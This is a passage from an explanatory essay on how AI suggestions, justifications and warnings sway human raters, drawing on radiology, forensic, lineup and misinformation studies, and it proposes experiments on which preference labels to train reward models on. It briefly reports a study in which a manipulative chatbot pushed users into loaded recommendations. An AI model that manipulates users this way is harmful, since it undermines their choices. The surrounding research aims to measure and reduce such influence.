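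Those figures can't show what caused the changes. The guidelines had changed between rounds, and GPT-4o had helped find patterns for the new ones, so a model had some influence even on annotators who never saw its answers. The researchers had also picked many texts on which a model disagreed with the old label. The finished dataset has one final label per attribute, so anyone who trains on it can't see the expert's corrections.

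### Answering before seeing advice

Asking people for an answer before showing them advice is one kind of "cognitive forcing", a design that makes people think before they accept a suggestion. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs serve the same purpose.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient in 75% of meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw them only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient.

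| | All meals | Meals the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Advice and explanation shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

Forcing helped people resist wrong advice, but they still did much worse than people with no AI. Overall, forcing made no significant difference. When the AI was right, the averages imply that people picked the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it, so they also resisted some good advice. They rated the forcing designs as more complex. The figures combine all three designs, which did not differ significantly from one another, so they don't show the effect of answering first by itself.

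*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of recording a judgment before seeing an AI's answers. In the study, 19 veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start, and eight saw them only after recording their own. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists marked it as present 71% of the time if they had seen the flag from the start and 65% if they had answered first.

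Here too, answering first reduced agreement with both good and bad advice. On findings that radiologists usually agree about, it lowered accuracy from 96% to 94% when the AI was right and raised it from 62% to 66% when the AI was wrong. At those rates, it would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were right less than two-thirds of the time. The study had so few radiologists, though, that chance could explain these differences. Fogliato and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments with non-experts. One found a marginal gain from answering first, and the other found no difference.

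Newer studies give little reason to expect better results from asking people to put in extra effort. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested 150 people who planned a trip and a work presentation with a manipulative chatbot. Participants followed 71.7% of its loaded recommendations without a warning and 53.7% when a warning appeared at the time. When participants also had to write a reply to the warning, compliance was not significantly lower than with no warning. Each group had only 30 people, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit. The paper also cites Vejandla and colleagues' 2026 study of decisions about mental health emergencies, in which cognitive forcing did not reduce the effect of a biased AI.

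The main reason to collect a first label is therefore measurement. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) points out that without one, researchers can't tell whether a worker whose choice matches a recommendation actually followed it.

### The cost of an early commitment

A rater who has recorded a poor first label may stick to it. The radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's. Those 70 were about 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI's. These radiologists were also less likely than the others to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

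More revision would probably have helped these radiologists. The AI matched the reference diagnoses on 94% of findings, while the radiologists matched them on 90%, and their final answers still differed from the AI's on 11%. Each finding was either present or absent, so one side was right in every disagreement, and the AI must have been right in about two-thirds of them.

People don't always hold to their first judgment this strongly. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts moved on average about halfway from their first assessment to the AI's (a weight on advice of 0.51), and they gave the advice more weight under time pressure. These experts gave numbers and could move partway, whereas the radiologists had to reverse a yes or a no.

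Explanations may also make people less likely to keep their first judgment. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) reports that people predicting sale prices stayed closer to their first predictions when the AI's prediction came without an explanation. One common type of explanation, which lists how much each feature contributed to the AI's prediction, tended to move people's predictions towards the AI's.

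Recording both answers can discourage raters from changing their first one. *Barriers to AI Adoption* notes that the procedure shows workers that someone is tracking how often they adopt recommendations. Raters who worry about looking careless may defend a label they no longer believe. A platform can reduce that pressure by promising not to count revisions against them and keeping that promise.

Staging may add little time. Radiologists in both groups spent an average of about 190 seconds per image. Preference labelling with two additional screens would probably take longer, but a developer can stage only some of the pairs. If the first judgment takes two minutes and the later stages take one, staging every pair adds 50% to the labelling time, and staging a random tenth adds 5%.

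### Evidence before verdicts

Forensic examiners face a similar problem when they compare a smudged mark from a crime scene with a suspect's fingerprint. If they study the suspect's print first, they may think they see its features in the smudge. Under a method called linear sequential unmasking, they analyse and document the crime-scene mark before they see the suspect's print, and they record any later change to that analysis. An expanded version also covers other kinds of information, and examiners see the more objective and relevant items before the more suggestive ones.

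*A Forensic Science-Based Model* (2025) recommends the expanded version for forensic mental health assessments. It argues that experts need an external structure because being aware of their own biases is not enough. It does not test whether the method makes these assessments more accurate.

Some experimental evidence suggests that a suggested number, or anchor, influences people less when they see it after background information. In *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people estimated quantities after reading both. The researchers divided the distance between the estimate and the anchor by the distance between the true value and the anchor, so a lower figure means a stronger influence. The average was 0.51 when the anchor came before the background and 0.68 when it came after. The paper reports an effect size of 0.52 standard deviations, but its averages imply about 0.79, so the size of the effect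 is uncertain.

Leaving out the verdict can help more than delaying it. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* asked 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts whether to send medical or police help to people in a mental health crisis. Their decisions were unbiased without AI. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same AI only flagged a feature of the case, their decisions stayed unbiased. This result fits the earlier fact-checking result, in which evidence alone helped raters without significantly misleading them.

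A quotation can still let the rater guess which response the model rated higher, for example if the model quotes only the weakest sentence of response 1. Showing evidence about both responses, or letting the rater choose what to look up, would reduce this problem.

### Recording confidence at the first judgment

Police lineups already have a version of this rule. Lebensfeld and Smalarz list several best practices for lineups, including recording how confident the witness is immediately after they decide. If investigators follow these practices, a witness's confidence can help them judge whether the identification is accurate.

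Another practice is to have the lineup run by someone who doesn't know which person is the suspect. In a 2016 experiment by Charman and Quiroz, people who did know were far more likely to smile when the witness picked the suspect, and mistaken witnesses became more confident. So a confidence rating can be inflated even if the witness gives it immediately. Anyone who talks to a rater before the first label is locked should likewise not know which response the model or the developer prefers.

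A second confidence rating can reveal doubts that people don't mention. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2018), in *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, asked 119 students to identify the culprits in four filmed crimes and rate their confidence. Two days later, the students had to explain their four decisions, two of which the researchers had altered. Average confidence fell from 69% to 44% for the altered decisions and from 71% to 66% for the others.

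The students objected immediately to only 19% of the alterations. Even if their confidence had dropped to zero in all of those cases, and by the usual 5 points in the rest, the average would have fallen by about 17 points instead of 25, so some students who said nothing at the time must also have lost more confidence than usual. A platform that shows raters a record of an earlier choice could ask for their confidence again and check the record if it has dropped sharply.

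Recording a judgment may also make raters more confident in what they learn next. In the burglary experiment by Wulff and colleagues, among people who received no warning, those who took a memory test before hearing the narrative remembered 23% of the misdescribed details correctly, with an average confidence of 74 out of 100. Those who didn't take the earlier test remembered 38% correctly, with an average confidence of 51.

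### What warnings achieve

The timing of a warning matters. Wulff and colleagues found that a warning straight after the misleading narrative helped people who had taken the earlier test. In a second experiment, with 123 participants, a warning given a day later, just before the final test, made no significant difference. They also describe a 2022 experiment by Chan, O'Donnell and Manley in which a warning given promptly still helped when the final test came 48 hours later. If raters have read an unreliable justification, a developer should tell them it is unreliable soon afterwards, not when they re-rate the pair.

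A general warning may also lead people to distrust accurate information. In the first experiment by Wulff and colleagues, among people who had taken the earlier test, accuracy on the correctly described details was 68% with the warning and 79% without it. That difference could be due to chance. If it is real, the warning lowered accuracy on these details almost as much as it raised accuracy on the misdescribed ones.

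Warnings about altered records seem to make people object sooner, but not more often overall. Before showing some students the altered outcomes, Sagana and colleagues told them that procedural errors can occur in identifications. The published odds imply that these students noticed about 30% of the alterations immediately, compared with 19% in a control group that received no warning, but this difference was not significant. Two other groups, which were warned only after this measurement, noticed about 14%, significantly less than the students warned in advance. Because all three comparison groups were unwarned at the time, the evidence for earlier detection is somewhat stronger than the comparison with the control group alone suggests.

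Across all groups, students had noticed 61% of the alterations by the end of the final questionnaire, and no warning had significantly raised the total. Early objections are still useful because they let a labelling platform correct a false record before the rater starts to justify it.

Warning people about a model's errors only partly prevents them from repeating those errors. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), 175 students classified fictional tissue samples with help from an AI that was always wrong about one type. Students misclassified 29% of that type if they knew nothing about the AI's accuracy, 20% if they read that 80% of its recommendations were correct, and 13% if they read that 20% were wrong. Only the difference between 29% and 13% was clearly more than chance, and only in the second half of the assisted trials. In a later experiment, students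 who were warned still made more errors with the AI than students who worked without it.

### Which label to train on

Whether to use the first or the revised label depends on what the developer wants to learn and what the rater saw between the two. First labels are better when raters represent a community's tastes, since a colleague's opinion or a persuasive critique would replace some of those tastes with someone else's. They are also better for majority votes, because copied labels reduce the effective number of raters. The same is true for grading a model whose suggestions the raters saw, since labels influenced by such suggestions made GPT-4 look better in the study by Schroeder and colleagues.

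Revised labels are better when the new information corrects a checkable mistake, as with the eggs, or clarifies a guideline that raters are supposed to follow. The developer should first confirm on items with known answers that this kind of information makes labels more accurate.

If a developer can't tell whether the revised labels are better, they can train one reward model on each set of labels and compare the models on pairs with independently established answers. Averaging the labels has limited use. If 55% of first labels and 38.5% of revised labels favour A, the average is about 47%, which is wrong whether or not the justification was sound. Dropping every pair with a changed label removes many of the close comparisons and leaves the reward model with mostly easy examples.

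### An experiment with four groups

To subtract ordinary drift and measure changes in both directions, researchers could have four raters independently label each of 1,000 pairs in which one response is known to be better. They would then randomly assign one of the four to each of these conditions and ask for a second label a week later:

- the pair alone
- a sound justification for the better response
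- an unsound justification for the worse response
- a co-rater's bare verdict for the worse response

The sound and unsound justifications should match in length, tone and stated confidence, so that they differ mainly in whether their claims are true. Both justifications and the bare verdict should be attributed to the same source. Otherwise, a difference between the effects of the bare verdict and the unsound justification might only show that raters trust a model more than a colleague. The screen should not show the first label, because seeing it might make raters repeat it for consistency. Afterwards, the researchers should tell raters which claims were false and keep the experimental labels out of training data.

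Suppose 700 of the 1,000 first labels in each condition favour the better response. All the numbers here are invented:

| What the rater sees | Better to worse | Worse to better | Total changed | Final labels for the better response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pair alone | 60 | 60 | 120 (12%) | 700 |
| Sound justification | 30 | 180 | 210 (21%) | 850 |
| Unsound justification | 250 | 20 | 270 (27%) | 470 |
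| Co-rater's bare verdict | 150 | 40 | 190 (19%) | 590 |

Raters changed 27% of labels after the unsound justification and 12% with no new information, a difference of 15 percentage points, or 150 labels. This difference understates the loss of correct labels, which was 230 relative to the condition with no new information. The justification caused 190 extra switches to the worse response and prevented 40 switches to the better one. The prevented switches added to the loss of correct labels but lowered the total number of changes.

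The same excess could also occur without net harm. If a confusing message led to 135 switches in each direction, raters would again change 27% of labels, but 700 would still favour the better response. The message would make the labels noisier without pushing them towards either side. The sound justification corrected a net 150 labels, but its excess was 9 points, so counting changes alone makes it look like a milder influence than the unsound one.

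The bare verdict accounts for a loss of 110 correct labels, and adding false reasons to it accounts for the loss of another 120. A fifth group that read a neutral summary of both responses would show whether reading any extra text makes people reconsider.

If the labels were independent, the 95% margin of error on the 15-point excess would be about 3.4 points. It would be wider in practice because some raters change their minds more readily than others. With 20 raters in each condition, 50 pairs per rater and a correlation of 0.1 between changes by the same rater, the margin would be about 8 points. Recruiting more raters who each judge fewer pairs would narrow it.

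### When no response is objectively better

When neither of two good poems is better, the table can't be organized around the better response. Researchers can instead label the poems A and B at random, then randomly decide which poem each justification supports. Suppose 61% of raters choose A after reading an argument for A, and 39% choose A after reading an argument for B. The 22-point difference would measure how much the label depends on which argument the rater happened to read, without implying that either choice was wrong.

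Researchers can then compare true and false arguments, as with the pancake recipe. This works even for arguments about taste, because they usually contain claims that anyone can check, such as that a poem rhymes throughout or mentions the user's dog. If the true version moves the share by 22 points and the false version by 20, raters are responding to almost any argument. If the false version moves it by only 3, they are mostly checking the claims against the poems.

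Researchers could collect a third label some weeks later, with no message, to see whether the change lasts. A lasting change could mean that the argument taught the rater to notice something, or that the rater is still repeating a persuasive claim, so researchers would need to compare how long the effects of true and false claims last. Checking raters' consistency before the experiment would help identify those with no stable preference.

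The developer then has to decide which influences are acceptable, ideally before seeing the results. If they want to know what ordinary readers enjoy, they should train on the first labels. If they want the judgment of readers who have considered the best case for each poem, they should show every rater both arguments, in random order, and train on the revised labels.
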